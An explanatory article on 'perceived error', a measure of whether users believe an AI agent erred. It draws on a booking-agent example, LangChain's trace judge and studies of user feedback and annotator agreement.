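# Perceived error as an evaluation target: measuring whether users would judge an AI agent's output as wrong

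## What a perceived error is

Perceived error is a measure used in evaluating AI agents. It records whether the person an agent worked for thought it had made a mistake, which can differ from whether it did. The name and a working definition come from *Building a 100x Cheaper Trace Judge with Fireworks*, which LangChain wrote in June 2026 with Fireworks. LangChain sells software for building and monitoring agents, and Fireworks trains and hosts models. The "judge" in the title is a language model that evaluates conversations, and LangChain now sells one that detects perceived errors. Designers at Google had distinguished perceived from actual errors some years earlier.

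### One agent and its records

An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps, using tools, on a user's behalf. For example, an employee might ask a company's meeting-booking agent for "half an hour with Dana on Tuesday the 13th, please". A language model reads the message, calls a tool to search the two calendars, picks a free slot, calls a second tool to create the event, and writes back to confirm. If the search finds the wrong Dana, the slot and the invitation will also be wrong. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives this compounding of mistakes as one reason agents are harder to evaluate than a model that answers a single question.

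Suppose the agent has handled 10,000 such sessions and monitoring software has recorded each one. A *trace* holds everything that happened in response to one user message: the message itself, the tool calls, their results, and the reply. LangChain's *Observability concepts* describes a *thread* as the whole conversation, made up of successive traces. When the employee later asks "can we make it 45 minutes?", the thread gains a second trace.

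Perceived error has to be evaluated over a whole thread, because the employee's opinion of the first reply can only appear in a later message. The first trace ends with a confident confirmation regardless of what the calendar contains. LangChain's documentation therefore limits its detector to threads of at least two traces.

Determining whether the booking is actually right requires a *ground truth*, a reference that does not depend on what the employee thinks. This can be a known answer, a test, or a verified final state. An output that fails against this reference is an *objective error*. For a booking agent, the natural reference is the calendar. In Anthropic's flight-booking example, an agent may finish by saying it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

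*WorkBench Revisited* (Styles and Miller, 2026) scores office agents in this way. Its benchmark gives an agent a simulated workplace, with a calendar of 300 events, an inbox of 500 emails and three other databases, and sets it 690 tasks. A program then compares the state the agent leaves behind with the state in an answer key, so the score is objective in the sense that it doesn't depend on a user's opinion. The key can still be wrong. When Styles and Miller corrected faults in the benchmark's answers, wording and scoring, GPT-4's result rose from 49% to 57% with no change to the model.

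### The definition and its two exclusions

LangChain defines a perceived error as a case where "the user thinks the assistant made a mistake or produced something that needed correction". The second half of the definition is broader than the first, because a user can think a draft agenda needs correction even if it contains no mistakes. LangChain's sample verdict also fits the booking agent. Its value is true, and the reason given is that the user corrects the meeting date the assistant used.

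What the definition turns on is a belief, and nobody can observe a belief directly. LangChain infers it from what the two sides write, for instance when a user repeats a request or the assistant admits a mistake. (By August 2026, in Broekhuizen, Karkhanis and Trivedy (2026), in *Introducing LangSmith Tuned Evaluators, starting with Perceived Error*, the company's wording had shifted towards evidence that the agent had gone wrong.)

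LangChain's June article says what the measure leaves out: it judges neither objective correctness nor user happiness.

An output can be correct and still be a perceived error. For example, an employee asks an agent to book Thursday at two, and it does. She then replies, "No, I said Friday." The thread shows that she wrote Thursday, but it still contains a perceived error because she thinks the agent made a mistake. A reviewer who marked perceived error as false because the agent was right would be judging the agent's correctness instead of the user's view of it.

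Perceived error is different from unhappiness, though the two are easy to confuse. Suppose a colleague asks whether Dana has any time before Friday's deadline, and the agent correctly answers that she is on leave until Monday. He replies, "Great, there goes the launch." He is annoyed by the news but has no complaint about the agent's answer, so this is not a perceived error. LangChain gives a similar example, in which a correct answer frustrates the user because of its content. A happy user can also report a mistake, as in "Lovely, thank you! Just shift it to the 13th, you've put the 14th."

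Even with this exclusion, perceived error stays fairly close to dissatisfaction as researchers use the word. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) treats dissatisfaction as an affective reaction that arises when a user perceives a response as failing their intent, preferences or needs. The paper uses 107 English conversations in which ChatGPT users had themselves marked the responses that dissatisfied them. One user asked for an Instagram bio for a shop selling Apple Watches and replied to the result with "SHORTER". The complaint was about length, not accuracy, but it would still plausibly count under the second half of LangChain's definition, since the user wanted the text changed. Unlike perceived error, dissatisfaction as the paper defines it requires a feeling, so a cheerful correction might not count as dissatisfaction.

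### Right or wrong, noticed or not

Whether the output was wrong and whether the user thought so are two yes-or-no questions, so every thread belongs in one of four boxes.

| | The user thinks it is wrong | The user thinks it is right |
|---|---|---|
| **The output is wrong** | The agent books the 14th instead of the 13th, and the user corrects it | *Missed error*: the agent books 3 pm in the wrong time zone, and nobody notices |
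| **The output is right** | *False alarm*: the agent declines to break a scheduling rule, and the user takes this for a failure | The agent books the requested slot, and the user accepts it |

The wrong date is the simplest case. The employee knew which day she wanted and the agent's reply stated the day it had booked, so she could compare the two at a glance.

She doesn't notice the time zone error during the conversation. She works in London and asks for 3 pm, but the agent creates the event for 3 pm New York time, which is 8 pm in London, and reports "Booked for 3 pm on Tuesday". The reply matches her request, so she thanks the agent and closes the window. She may well discover the error on Tuesday, when Dana doesn't appear, but the conversation will already have ended with her thanking the agent.

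Styles and Miller report a real failure that could go unnoticed in the same way. The task was to check whether a colleague had overdue tasks and, if so, to book a half-hour meeting with him. He had none, but the model counted two tasks due that day as overdue and booked the meeting. WorkBench has no human users, so we can only guess whether anyone would have caught this. Still, a person who delegates both the check and the booking has little reason to repeat the check.

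WorkBench also has a counterpart to the false alarm in the table. A user asks the agent to push the first meeting of the day back by two hours. The instructions forbid meetings that end after 6 pm, and this one would then end at 6:30, so the agent rightly declines. An employee who had forgotten the rule might type "that didn't work, try again". The benchmark's answer key mistakenly had the meeting moved, so models that correctly refused were marked wrong until Styles and Miller repaired the task.

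Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) describe both mismatches between perceived and actual error in *Reading Between the Lines*, their analysis of how developers at Google write to a coding assistant. They note that a developer may be frustrated by a correct response they do not understand, or satisfied with a plausible one that is subtly incorrect. They regard this as a basic difficulty for any evaluation that relies on user feedback.

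In the remaining case, the booking is correct and the employee accepts it, with a "thanks" or with silence. Someone who has only the messages can't distinguish this case from the accepted booking in the wrong time zone. The text of a thread can help show whether the employee accepts a booking (the table's columns), but telling whether the booking is correct (the rows) requires checking the calendar.

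The table also fixes how the two error counts relate. Perceived errors are the noticed errors plus the false alarms. Objective errors are the noticed errors plus the missed ones. Subtract one from the other and the noticed errors cancel:

perceived errors − objective errors = false alarms − missed errors

The two rates can therefore be equal even when users and the ground truth disagree about many threads. Suppose, hypothetically, that the 10,000 threads include 600 noticed errors, 400 missed errors and 400 false alarms. Both rates are 10%, but the user's opinion differs from the ground truth in 800 threads.

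### Google's earlier categories

Google's People + AI Research group (PAIR) publishes the *People + AI Guidebook* (2019, revised May 2021), a handbook for people who design AI products. Its chapter *Errors + Graceful Failure* sorts errors by whether the user perceives them, and includes categories close to both missed errors and false alarms.

*Context errors*, a term Google PAIR already used in the 2019 edition's summary of the chapter, are perceived errors. The system works as intended, but the user sees an error because the product explained its actions badly, didn't match the user's understanding of it, or acted on poor assumptions. In the chapter's example, a friend's flight confirmation arrives by email and the software turns it into a calendar event that the user neither wants nor needs. The chapter also describes *failstates*, in which the system cannot give the right answer or any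 answer. Some failstates are correct negatives. For example, a user shows an animal-recognition app a species missing from its training data, and the app correctly returns no match, but the user thinks there should have been one. The refusal to move a meeting past 6 pm is similar, except that the agent is limited by a rule rather than by its abilities.

In a *background error*, the system is not working correctly, but neither the user nor the system registers it. For example, a search engine may return a false result that the searcher cannot recognise as false. The booking in the wrong time zone is also a background error, because the employee did not notice it and the calendar tool accepted 3 pm New York time as a valid entry, so the software logged no failure. This category adds to the four boxes by also considering whether the system detects the error. Had the calendar tool returned an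 error message, the team could have found the failed booking in its logs even if the employee never noticed. Google PAIR warns that user feedback is unlikely to reveal errors that leave no such sign, and recommends a dedicated quality-assurance process for them.

According to the chapter, perceived errors also depend heavily on the person. A recommender that is useful 60% of the time may be a success to one user and a failure to another. Someone new to a music service may not mind irrelevant suggestions that they would call errors after a year of marking favourites. By this reasoning, the same booking can be a perceived error in one employee's thread but not in another's.

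The phrase "poor assumptions" covers outputs that are hard to classify as right or wrong. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) describes a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later objects that it should be vegan. The recipe met the request as typed but not the user's actual need. Such cases are common enough to affect an error count. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model sort critical feedback from real conversations, it classified only 47.9% of the cases as holding a lesson for every future user with the same question. A human annotator reviewed 165 of the model's classifications and marked 86.1% of them correct. An employee who dislikes early meetings but has never said so will likewise correct an agent that books one for 8 am. Whether that booking was an objective error depends on whether the team's ground truth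 includes her unstated preference, which someone has to decide before counting errors.

### Why a team would want the measure

The booking agent's team can rarely check live sessions against a correct answer, because production traces come without reference outputs (LangChain, *Evaluation concepts*). Ratings are also rare. The Google developers studied by Nam and colleagues gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on only 0.6% of turns and in only 2% of conversations. If 2% of the 10,000 booking sessions were rated, about 200 would have a rating. For most of the other 9,800, the only evidence of what the user thought would be their next message.

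## Writing the definition: whose judgement, on what information

To turn those messages into labels, the booking agent's team needs a written rule that a reviewer or a model can apply to any thread. LangChain's one-sentence definition doesn't specify how to find out what the user thinks, what to look at, how long to wait, or whether a small error counts as much as a large one. The same thread can get different labels depending on how the team settles these questions.

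### Whose judgement counts

Only the actual user knows what she thought, so the obvious method is to ask her. DialPort, a Carnegie Mellon website where the public could talk to several research dialogue systems, had thumbs-up and thumbs-down icons for single turns and for the whole dialogue. But few users rate anything, as the Google figures showed, and paid testers are a poor replacement. *Beyond Turing* (Eskenazi, Mehri and colleagues, 2019) describes a paid tester who asks a restaurant system for Eritrean food and says yes when it asks her to confirm that she wants any kind of food. Someone who wanted dinner would probably have objected, but the tester is paid to finish the dialogue.

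An outside reviewer can label every thread but has to guess at the user's opinion. Eskenazi and colleagues tested how much the user's next message improves the guess. Four co-authors rated 120 system responses from four collections of dialogues on a scale from 1 (no user satisfaction) to 5 (complete satisfaction). They scored each response once from the dialogue up to that point and once with the user's next turn added. Their scores without the next turn were too high in 35.0% of cases and too low in 18.6%. In one dialogue, a bus-information system asks a caller where he is leaving from, gets the answer "eight", and replies with an example of how to ask for a bus. That reply scored 2 without the caller's next turn, in which he named a street, and 5 with it.

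The raters also agreed more with each other when they saw the next turn. On the bus dialogues, Fleiss' kappa rose from 0.36 to 0.62, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But the callers never gave a score, so the second rating is still only a better-informed guess at the user's opinion.

An expert reviewer will find errors that the user could not have found, which is useful for labelling objective error but a drawback when measuring perceived error. One compromise is to imagine a typical user. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) covers *verifiers*, which judge whether an agent that operates websites by clicking and typing has succeeded. It counts a task as successful if a reasonable user would consider it done. A reviewer then doesn't have to guess at one person's temperament, but the rule has to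 state what reasonable users care about. The Microsoft team assumes that they would not forgive an unrequested warranty in the shopping basket but would forgive rounding $5.95 to $6, although an accountant might not.

A model can also try to predict the user's reaction before the user replies, but results from Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggest caution. They had a language model revise each response twice, once with the user's criticism and once without, and kept the cases where only the revision made with the criticism fixed the problem. A stronger model, which did not see the criticism, then chose the better revision or declared a tie. On real conversations, it chose the fixed revision in only 34% of cases when one model wrote the revisions and 54% when another did. However, the labels for which revisions fixed the problem were unreliable on these conversations (kappa of only 0.24 with a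 human annotator). On artificially damaged responses, where the labels were much more reliable, it chose the fixed revision in 55% and 81% of cases, respectively. The task is easier for LangChain's detector because its input includes the user's objection.

### How LangChain's wording moved

In its June wording, LangChain uses the actual user's judgement. The company is less clear about whose judgement it means in later descriptions, including the August announcement, the current documentation, and the *LangSmith Tuned Evaluators Custom Evaluator Request*, a form for customers who want other detectors.

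| Text | What the detector looks for | Evidence listed |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain, June article | The user thinks the assistant made a mistake or that its output needed correction | User corrections, rejected actions, repeated requests, the assistant's admissions of error |
| Broekhuizen and colleagues, August announcement | Evidence that the agent made a mistake, misunderstood, or took the interaction the wrong way | The June list, plus contradictory responses, persistent misunderstandings and unresolved outcomes |
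| LangChain, current documentation | The same evidence, but the verdict is true "when the user appears to perceive an error" | The same as in August |
| LangChain, request form | The agent appears to have made a mistake, misunderstood, or failed to resolve the issue | None |

Two of the added signs, contradictory responses and unresolved outcomes, can occur without the user perceiving an error. Suppose the agent writes "Booked for 3 pm" and, two messages later, "I've added the agenda to your 4 pm meeting". The employee is thinking about the agenda and replies "perfect". This thread has no perceived error under the June definition, because she shows no sign of having noticed the contradiction, but it contains a contradictory response under the August list. In another thread, an employee asks for a slot this week, the agent finds none and offers to try next week, and she never answers. The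 outcome is unresolved, but she may have given up in annoyance or she may have walked over to Dana's desk to arrange the meeting in person.

These additions move the target from what the user thought towards what an outsider can see in the transcript. In terms of the four boxes, the detector can now flag some missed errors, those that leave evidence in the text. It would still pass the booking in the wrong time zone, because the messages in that case are consistent. The June list had already moved slightly in this direction by including admissions of error, which come from the assistant rather than the user.

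There is a good case for the wider target if the team mainly wants to find failures. Users who give up silently leave no correction to detect, and the announcement presents the detector as a proxy for whether an agent meets users' needs. However, the resulting rate is harder to interpret, because it can fall when the agent stops contradicting itself, even if users complain as often as before. The documentation is also unclear about whether a contradiction that the user ignores should count. LangChain writes and maintains the detector's prompt, so customers have to read a sample of flagged threads to find out.

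### What the reviewer sees

For perceived error, the sensible starting point is to show reviewers what the user saw. LangChain gave its models the full user and assistant messages but no tool calls, because it hypothesised that the relevant signs lie mainly in the messages. It plans to test this. Seeing tool calls can also make a reviewer too generous. One of the annotators for the Microsoft paper describes a task that asked for a list of Brooklyn neighbourhood maps. The agent found the right page and extracted the names, so the annotator at first thought it had nearly succeeded. But the final answer left out the list, so a user would have received nothing.

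Messages alone can also give a reviewer too little information. If the calendar sits beside the chat window, the employee can see the event land on the 14th and type "wrong day", while a reviewer who has only the agent's "Done!" can't tell what she means. The reviewer needs to see whatever the product displayed, as well as the earlier conversation. *Context Does Matter* (2024) found that the amount of earlier dialogue shown to crowdworkers significantly changed their ratings. Too little context can mislead reviewers, though very long dialogues can also make them less accurate.

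The information an annotator sees can include another reviewer's opinion, and Rosset and colleagues measured the effect of this. They took 106 *trajectories*, step-by-step records of an agent's work on web tasks, and had two outside annotators label each one twice. In the first, blind stage, the annotators saw the task, the trajectory and an unscored list of criteria. In the second, they also saw the verifier's verdict and scores, and could say whether they agreed. They labelled both the *outcome*, whether the user's goal was achieved, and the *process*, how well the agent carried out the steps given the obstacles it met.

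| Who is compared, on what | Blind | After seeing the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators with the verifier, outcome | 79% agreement, kappa 0.39 | 91% agreement, kappa 0.63 |
| Annotators with each other, outcome | 79.6% agreement, kappa 0.57 | 82.5% agreement, kappa 0.53 |
| Annotators with each other, process | 72.8% agreement, kappa 0.45 | 72.8% agreement, kappa 0.40 |

Annotators changed 34 outcome judgements (16.6%) after seeing the verifier's verdict. In 31 of these, an annotator switched from success to failure, in agreement with the verifier. Some of the changes clearly corrected oversights. In one task, the agent had to find the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. It applied the right filters, and an annotator trusted the result until the verifier's output showed a cheaper car in the same list.

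Other annotators may have deferred to the verifier. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, because nobody received a deliberately wrong verdict. *Soda-Eval* (2024) used a similar design for ratings of dialogue responses and found that annotators moved towards GPT-4's ratings after seeing the issues it had detected, though some annotators moved much more than others. In the Microsoft data, the annotators came to agree much more with the verifier but hardly more with each other. Their kappa fell slightly, because "failure" had become the more common answer, which made chance agreement more likely.

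The rule has to state what the reviewer knows, because "what a reviewer would perceive" depends on it. The same annotators, labelling the same records, changed about one answer in six after they saw a verifier's report. The blind labels are the better model for perceived error, since employees don't receive a verifier's report with their bookings. Even those labels probably reflect closer reading than a user would do, because the annotators had a list of criteria and had practised on ten examples with known answers. Reviewers for the booking agent should therefore label threads before they see the judge's flag.

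Reviewers agree less about the quality of an agent's process than about whether it met the goal, which is a reason to ask about what the user received rather than the agent's individual steps. To judge process, reviewers have to decide what the agent could reasonably have done. If a website requires a login that the agent does not have, for example, the agent can get full marks for process even though the user gets nothing.

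### When to judge, and over how much of the conversation

Eskenazi and colleagues favour collecting a user's opinion during the interaction, since a later questionnaire depends on memory. LangChain's detector runs once a thread has been idle for a set period and finishes within 12 hours. For a meeting next Tuesday, either method will usually record an opinion formed before anyone knows whether the booking worked. Asking the employee on the Wednesday after the meeting would reveal the wrong time zone. Her answer would also be closer to a measure of objective error, because she would know by then about mistakes she couldn't see in the chat. A team can measure at both times, but it should keep the results separate.

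Whether labels apply to turns or whole threads affects what a count means. Labelling each turn shows where the problem arose and how often the user objected. A turn also usually fits a single category of feedback. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) labelled 443 user turns in 109 conversations, and only five fitted more than one category. However, some errors only show up over several turns, as when the agent agrees to a change of date and then keeps proposing the old one.

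A thread label, such as LangChain's, covers the whole exchange but counts one correction the same as six. Longer threads also have more chances to contain an error. If each user reply had an independent 5% chance of containing a complaint, about 10% of threads with two replies would contain one, compared with about 40% of threads with ten. The team could see its rate rise just because employees had begun giving the agent longer jobs. Recording the turn at which the user first objected makes this effect easier to spot.

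### Whether severity counts

LangChain's verdict is either true or false, so an agenda that runs too long counts the same as an invitation sent to the wrong Dana. Salesforce, which sells agents to businesses, ranks failures by severity, which helps a team decide what to fix first. Its training unit *Evaluate AI Agent Value* puts crashes, time-outs and dangerous fabrications in the top tier. The second tier is outputs that miss the user's goal, and the third is accurate outputs that are too wordy or leave the user with extra work.

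People and models grade errors differently, which is the objection to putting severity into the label. In *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025) changed a single character in Chinese descriptions of photographs so that a description gave the wrong age, gender, clothing colour or type of clothing. Twenty-five university students and four models rated each description from 0 to 100. The raters compared it with the photograph in some trials and with a correct description in others, although two of the models could only compare descriptions.

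The students rated gender errors the most severe, followed by colour, age and type of clothing. All four models also rated gender errors worst, but three of them scored colour errors too leniently. On average, the students scored colour errors 16 points lower than age errors, while GPT-4o scored them about 2 points higher. The fourth model, Doubao, roughly matched the students' order but separated the error types less clearly.

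The students rated colour and clothing-type errors as worse when they could see the photograph. In the original version of the experiment, which van Miltenburg and colleagues ran in 2020, participants rated colour errors as worse than gender errors. Photo captions are very different from calendar bookings, so the particular rankings matter less here than how easily they changed. It seems safer to keep the verdict as true or false and record severity in a separate field, based on the error's consequences for the user.

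### A specimen rule

A one-page rule for the booking agent, close to LangChain's June definition, might read:

1. Answer this question about the whole thread: at any point, did the user think the agent had made a mistake or produced something that needed correction? Answer *true*, *false* or *cannot tell*.
2. Report the user's opinion, even if you think it is mistaken. If you notice an error that the user did not, write it in the separate field for reviewers' findings and leave your answer as it is.
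3. Read all the messages in order, along with anything else the product displayed to the user. Do not look at tool calls, logs or another reviewer's or judge's verdict.
4. Label the thread once it has been quiet for 24 hours. Leave out complaints that arrive later or by another route.
5. Answer *true* if the user corrects the agent, rejects what it did, asks it to redo its work, repeats a request that it failed to meet, or acknowledges a mistake that the agent has admitted.
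6. Do not answer *true* merely because the user makes a new request, dislikes the facts, passes over a contradiction or stops writing.
7. Answer *cannot tell* if the user's messages fit both readings equally well, or if the user wrote nothing after the agent's first reply.
8. For every *true*, copy out the first message that shows it and note what the user objected to. Grade the severity separately: *minor* if one further message put things right, *serious* if the user gave up, did the work herself or had to apologise to someone else.

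### Six hard cases

A correct refusal may or may not count as a perceived error. In Salesforce's example, a user asks for current stock levels, and the agent rightly answers that it has no access to the inventory database and names a dashboard that has the figures. Salesforce calls this a technical success that the user experiences as a failure. Under the specimen rule, the reviewer needs some sign from the user that it felt like a failure. The reviewer labels the thread true if the user replies "But you could see it yesterday, try again", and false if the user replies "OK, I'll look there", even if the user is disappointed.

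For the employee who wrote Thursday and insists that she said Friday, the answer is true because her opinion takes priority under rule 2. The case is harder if she scrolls up and adds, "Sorry, my fault, I did say Thursday," since she no longer thinks the agent was wrong. The answer is still true because the question covers any point in the thread, but the reviewer notes that she withdrew the complaint. A team that cared only about users' final impressions would write rule 1 differently.

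A user who changes her mind can sound like one who is correcting an error. "Make it Wednesday instead, Dana's train is late" is a new request, so the label is false. "Wednesday, please" is less clear. If she originally asked for Wednesday, she is repeating a request the agent failed to meet, so the label is true. If she asked for Tuesday and got it, nothing suggests she blames the agent, and the label is false unless she adds something like "I told you".

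A request for a different style also counts as a perceived error. If the agent drafts an agenda and the employee replies, "Shorter, please," the thread is labelled true because, as with the Instagram bio, the user wants the text changed. "Now do a version for the client" is labelled false because it gives the agent a new task. Critics could fairly object that revision is a normal part of writing and that nobody calls a first draft an error. Teams can use the note required by rule 8 to count style complaints separately or leave them out.

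An agent may also correct itself unprompted: "I invited the wrong Dana. I've cancelled that and invited the right one." If the employee answers "good catch", the thread is marked true, because the employee now believes the agent made a mistake, even though she learnt of it from the agent. If she never replies, the reviewer can't know that she read the message, so the thread is marked false and the mistake is recorded in the field for reviewers' findings. If the agent picks the wrong Dana but fixes the choice before replying, the user sees no mistake, because it appears only in the tool calls.

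Finally, an employee asks the agent to book a room and adds, "Does it have a screen?" The agent confirms the booking and ignores the question. Under the specimen rule, the thread's label is true if she asks again, because she has repeated her request. If she writes only "thanks", the label is false and the reviewer notes the omission separately. Under LangChain's August wording, the label could still be true in that case, because her question remains unresolved.

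## Finding the signs users leave in conversations

The message a reviewer copies out under rule 8 will often be a correction, a repeated request or a rejected action. LangChain has listed these three user signs from the start. Users also undo an agent's work, interrupt the agent or leave. Any of these six signs can appear for reasons other than an error.

### What each sign looks like

| Sign | Example | Innocent explanation | What tells them apart |
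|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | The agent books the 14th, and the employee writes "the 13th, please" | She has changed her mind | Whether she asked for the 13th earlier |
| Repeated or rephrased request | She asks for a morning slot, gets 2 pm, and writes "something before noon" | She wants a second meeting of the same kind | Whether the agent met the first request |
| Rejected action | The agent proposes inviting the whole sales team, and she answers "no, don't send that" | She has just heard that the meeting is off | Whether the proposal matched her request, and any reason she gives |
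| Undoing the agent's work | She deletes the new event ten minutes later | Dana has fallen ill | Whether she creates a near-identical event with one detail changed |
| Interruption | She presses "stop" while the agent is writing the invitation | She has remembered another guest | Whether she then writes "wrong Dana" or "add Lee too" |
| Abandonment | The agent offers three slots, and she never replies | A colleague called her away | Usually nothing in the thread, though her later calendar entries may help |

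For most of these, a reviewer can ask whether the employee would have sent the same message to an agent that had done exactly what she wanted. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) uses a similar idea to build simulated users from recordings of developers working with coding agents. For each request a developer made, the system identifies what led to it, such as a finished step, a failing test or something the agent reported. A developer who asks for a test once a feature is ready would have asked any agent for it, but one who objects that the agent committed the code too early would have had no reason to object if it had waited.

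Repeated requests can be a misleading sign of whether a user is dissatisfied. In one of the English conversations that Saito and colleagues studied, a user asks for "10 more" unusual uses for a brick, gets them, and writes "5 more". The user had marked the ten as dissatisfying, although the request for more looks like a sign of enjoyment. In a Japanese conversation, a user who has already specified terrestrial television repeats this, writing "No, that's the one currently airing on terrestrial television." This user had not marked the response as dissatisfying, though the message would count as a correction under LangChain's definition.

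Users sometimes change the subject because they have given up on a topic, so a detector can also mistake a harmless sudden change for dissatisfaction. In an example from Saito and colleagues, a developer reads an explanation of how to build a search function and then sends only a line of code. The GPT-5.1 model they tested classified this as dissatisfaction when given both the explanation and the message, but the developer had reported none. Nam and colleagues labelled such cases "cannot judge", as they did when a developer pasted in a new error message without comment. If the assistant's last suggestion had directly caused the new error, they labelled the developer unsatisfied, so the reviewer had to work out where the error came from.

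Abandonment is the weakest of the six signs, although some systems treat it as strong evidence. *TRACE* (2026) describes a detector that passes suspect sessions to a search for the cause. The detector gives a weight of 1.0 to "explicit" signs, which include a thumbs-down, a failed tool call and an abrupt end to the session. Signs inferred from the user's language get 0.8 or 0.5. The detector multiplies each weight by its confidence in the sign, and the largest product becomes the session's score. A session goes to the search if it scores at least 0.7 or contains any explicit sign. One abrupt exit is therefore always enough, while signs weighted 0.5 are never enough on their own, however many there are. That seems wrong for a booking agent, whose users have good reason to leave once they have a meeting.

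The last message before a user leaves can help show whether they saw an error. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026), a study of messages to ChatGPT, notes that short thanks such as "ok thank you!" often close a successful exchange. An employee who thanks the agent and leaves probably saw no error, but one who leaves after the agent's third wrong suggestion may well have seen one.

### How common feedback is, and how well outsiders read it

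Many conversations contain some feedback that nobody asked for. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) reports a hand count from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large public collection of chats with language models. One of its authors read 223 English conversations of more than one turn and found feedback in 77 of them (35%). The 101 pieces of feedback comprised:

- 37 repeated or rephrased requests
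- 24 requests for clarification
- 18 corrections that told the model what to change
- 13 statements that it was wrong, without a correction
- 9 pieces of praise

Users repeated themselves slightly more often than they said outright that something was wrong, so a detector that looked only for words like "wrong" would miss a lot. But a request for clarification does not necessarily mean that the user saw a mistake, so the 35% is not a rate of perceived error.

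*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* gives a much higher figure, with feedback in more than half of users' later messages. But its LMSYS conversations were the ones where the earlier count had already found feedback, so they can't show how common feedback is in general. The study also found feedback in the user's second message in 30 of 34 conversations drawn at random from WildChat, a collection of everyday conversations with GPT models.

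Developers push back often too. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions in which open-source developers worked with coding agents. Developers interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure in another 45.7%, according to labels assigned by a language model. They kept only 59.4% of the code that agents wrote and chose not to commit most of the rest. Code review invites objections more than booking a meeting does, and these developers had volunteered to publish their sessions, so these figures aren't a suitable base rate for the booking team.

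People agree fairly well on which messages contain feedback. Cohen's kappa, another measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.65 in the 2024 count. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, it was 0.70 for whether a message contained feedback and 0.60 for which of six labels applied. The same study used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, to label whole conversations. The model found 35.9% of the messages with feedback, and 61.1% of the messages it flagged contained feedback. At those rates, for every 100 messages with feedback, it would find about 36 and wrongly flag about 23 others.

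### Comparing outsiders with the users themselves

Annotators can agree with one another and still be wrong about what the user thought. The studies that collected users' own judgments measured satisfaction, not whether the user had seen an error, so they are only an approximate guide to perceived error.

*Domain-Independent turn-level Dialogue Quality Evaluation via User Satisfaction Estimation* (2019) describes a small experiment with Amazon's Alexa. Eight users worked through 30 set goals. For half of the goals they rated each response, and for the other half they rated the interaction so far. Annotators then rated the same turns. Their ratings of single responses correlated well with the users' (0.76), but their ratings of the interaction so far did not (0.36). The annotators also agreed closely with each other on single responses (0.94) but poorly on the interaction so far (0.26). Perceived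 error is a judgement about a whole thread, so it is closer to rating the interaction so far, which was the harder task. However, a reviewer has less to weigh up when looking for one objection than when giving an overall rating.

Adding annotators makes the average rating more reliable, but that average can still differ consistently from the user's opinion. *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026) found that the reliability of satisfaction ratings was 0.30 for a single annotator and 0.69 for the average of a panel. *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search* (2022) compared the ratings of several annotators with those of the person who had done the searching. In about a third of conversations, the user's rating matched the minority of annotators.

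Saito and colleagues tested most directly whether a model could tell from a user's next message that the user had marked the previous response as dissatisfying. They scored each method by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average share of correct flags as a detector moves from its most confident flags to its least confident. Users had marked the previous response as dissatisfying before 147 of the 824 messages, so random guessing would score 17.8%. GPT-5.1 scored 25.9% when it saw only the user's message and 19.9% when it also saw the previous response. The best method, a small model trained on the data, scored 33.2%.

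These scores are low partly because the labels can reflect dislike that the user never mentioned, which no reader could find in the next message. Perceived error may be easier to detect, since someone who thinks a meeting is on the wrong day has a practical reason to say so. Still, the low scores are a reason not to treat a thread without complaints as proof that the user had none.

### Whether users' feedback tells a model something new

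Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that users' criticism also contains information that models can't find on their own. To test this with known errors, they used the artificially damaged responses mentioned earlier. These began as answers to 500 difficult questions, many about code or mathematics, and the model Gemini 3 Flash damaged each one in four ways. It swapped a cause with its effect, left out a crucial detail, replaced a name with a related but wrong one, or reversed a logical condition. In their example of an omission, a command to delete inactive accounts loses the word "inactive" and so deletes every account.

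Gemini, not users, wrote the feedback on these answers after planting the errors in them. It wrote three comments on each answer: one explained how to fix the error, one described the problem, and one said only that the answer was wrong. Two models then tried to improve the damaged answers with and without the comments. The researchers tested the two less detailed comments on a smaller set of answers.

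| Comment the model received | Errors fixed by Gemini 3 Flash | Errors fixed by Qwen3-8B, a smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| The answer is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What the problem is | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

(Elsewhere the paper gives the smaller model's results as 42.7% without a comment and 77.9% with the full one.)

Even a comment stating only that something was wrong helped, which is encouraging because real complaints are often that short. But Gemini fixed most of the planted errors without any comment, so "can not detect" in the paper's title applies to only a minority of them. The comments were also unusually good, because the model that wrote them had planted the errors itself. Real users can be vague or mistaken. For example, one ChatGPT user quoted in *From Retrieval to Synthesis* argued that the answer must be wrong because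 a friend had scored 84 out of 100.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues therefore repeated the test with 1,000 pieces of criticism that people had written in real conversations. Giving the models the criticism raised the share of problems resolved from 70% to 89% for the larger model and from 26% to 53% for the smaller one. A problem counted as resolved if a judge found that the new answer did what the user had asked, so a model that had read the user's request had an obvious advantage. The judge's verdicts on this set also agreed poorly with a human's, as noted earlier. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how many real errors models miss, but better evidence that they often fail to guess what a particular user will object to, which is a good reason to read the user's reply.

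### What users object to

Users mostly dislike responses for reasons other than factual error. In *UXBench Pro*, Hong, Lei and colleagues (2026) built 1,000 test cases from the logs of a widely used Chinese AI assistant. They started with 71,221 sessions in which users had given explicit negative feedback, removed those where the question itself seemed to be at fault, and balanced the rest across 12 kinds of task. Factual errors account for 6.8% of the final cases, while excessive length and poor formatting account for 34.7%. Length, misunderstood intent and incomplete work together make up 63.8%.

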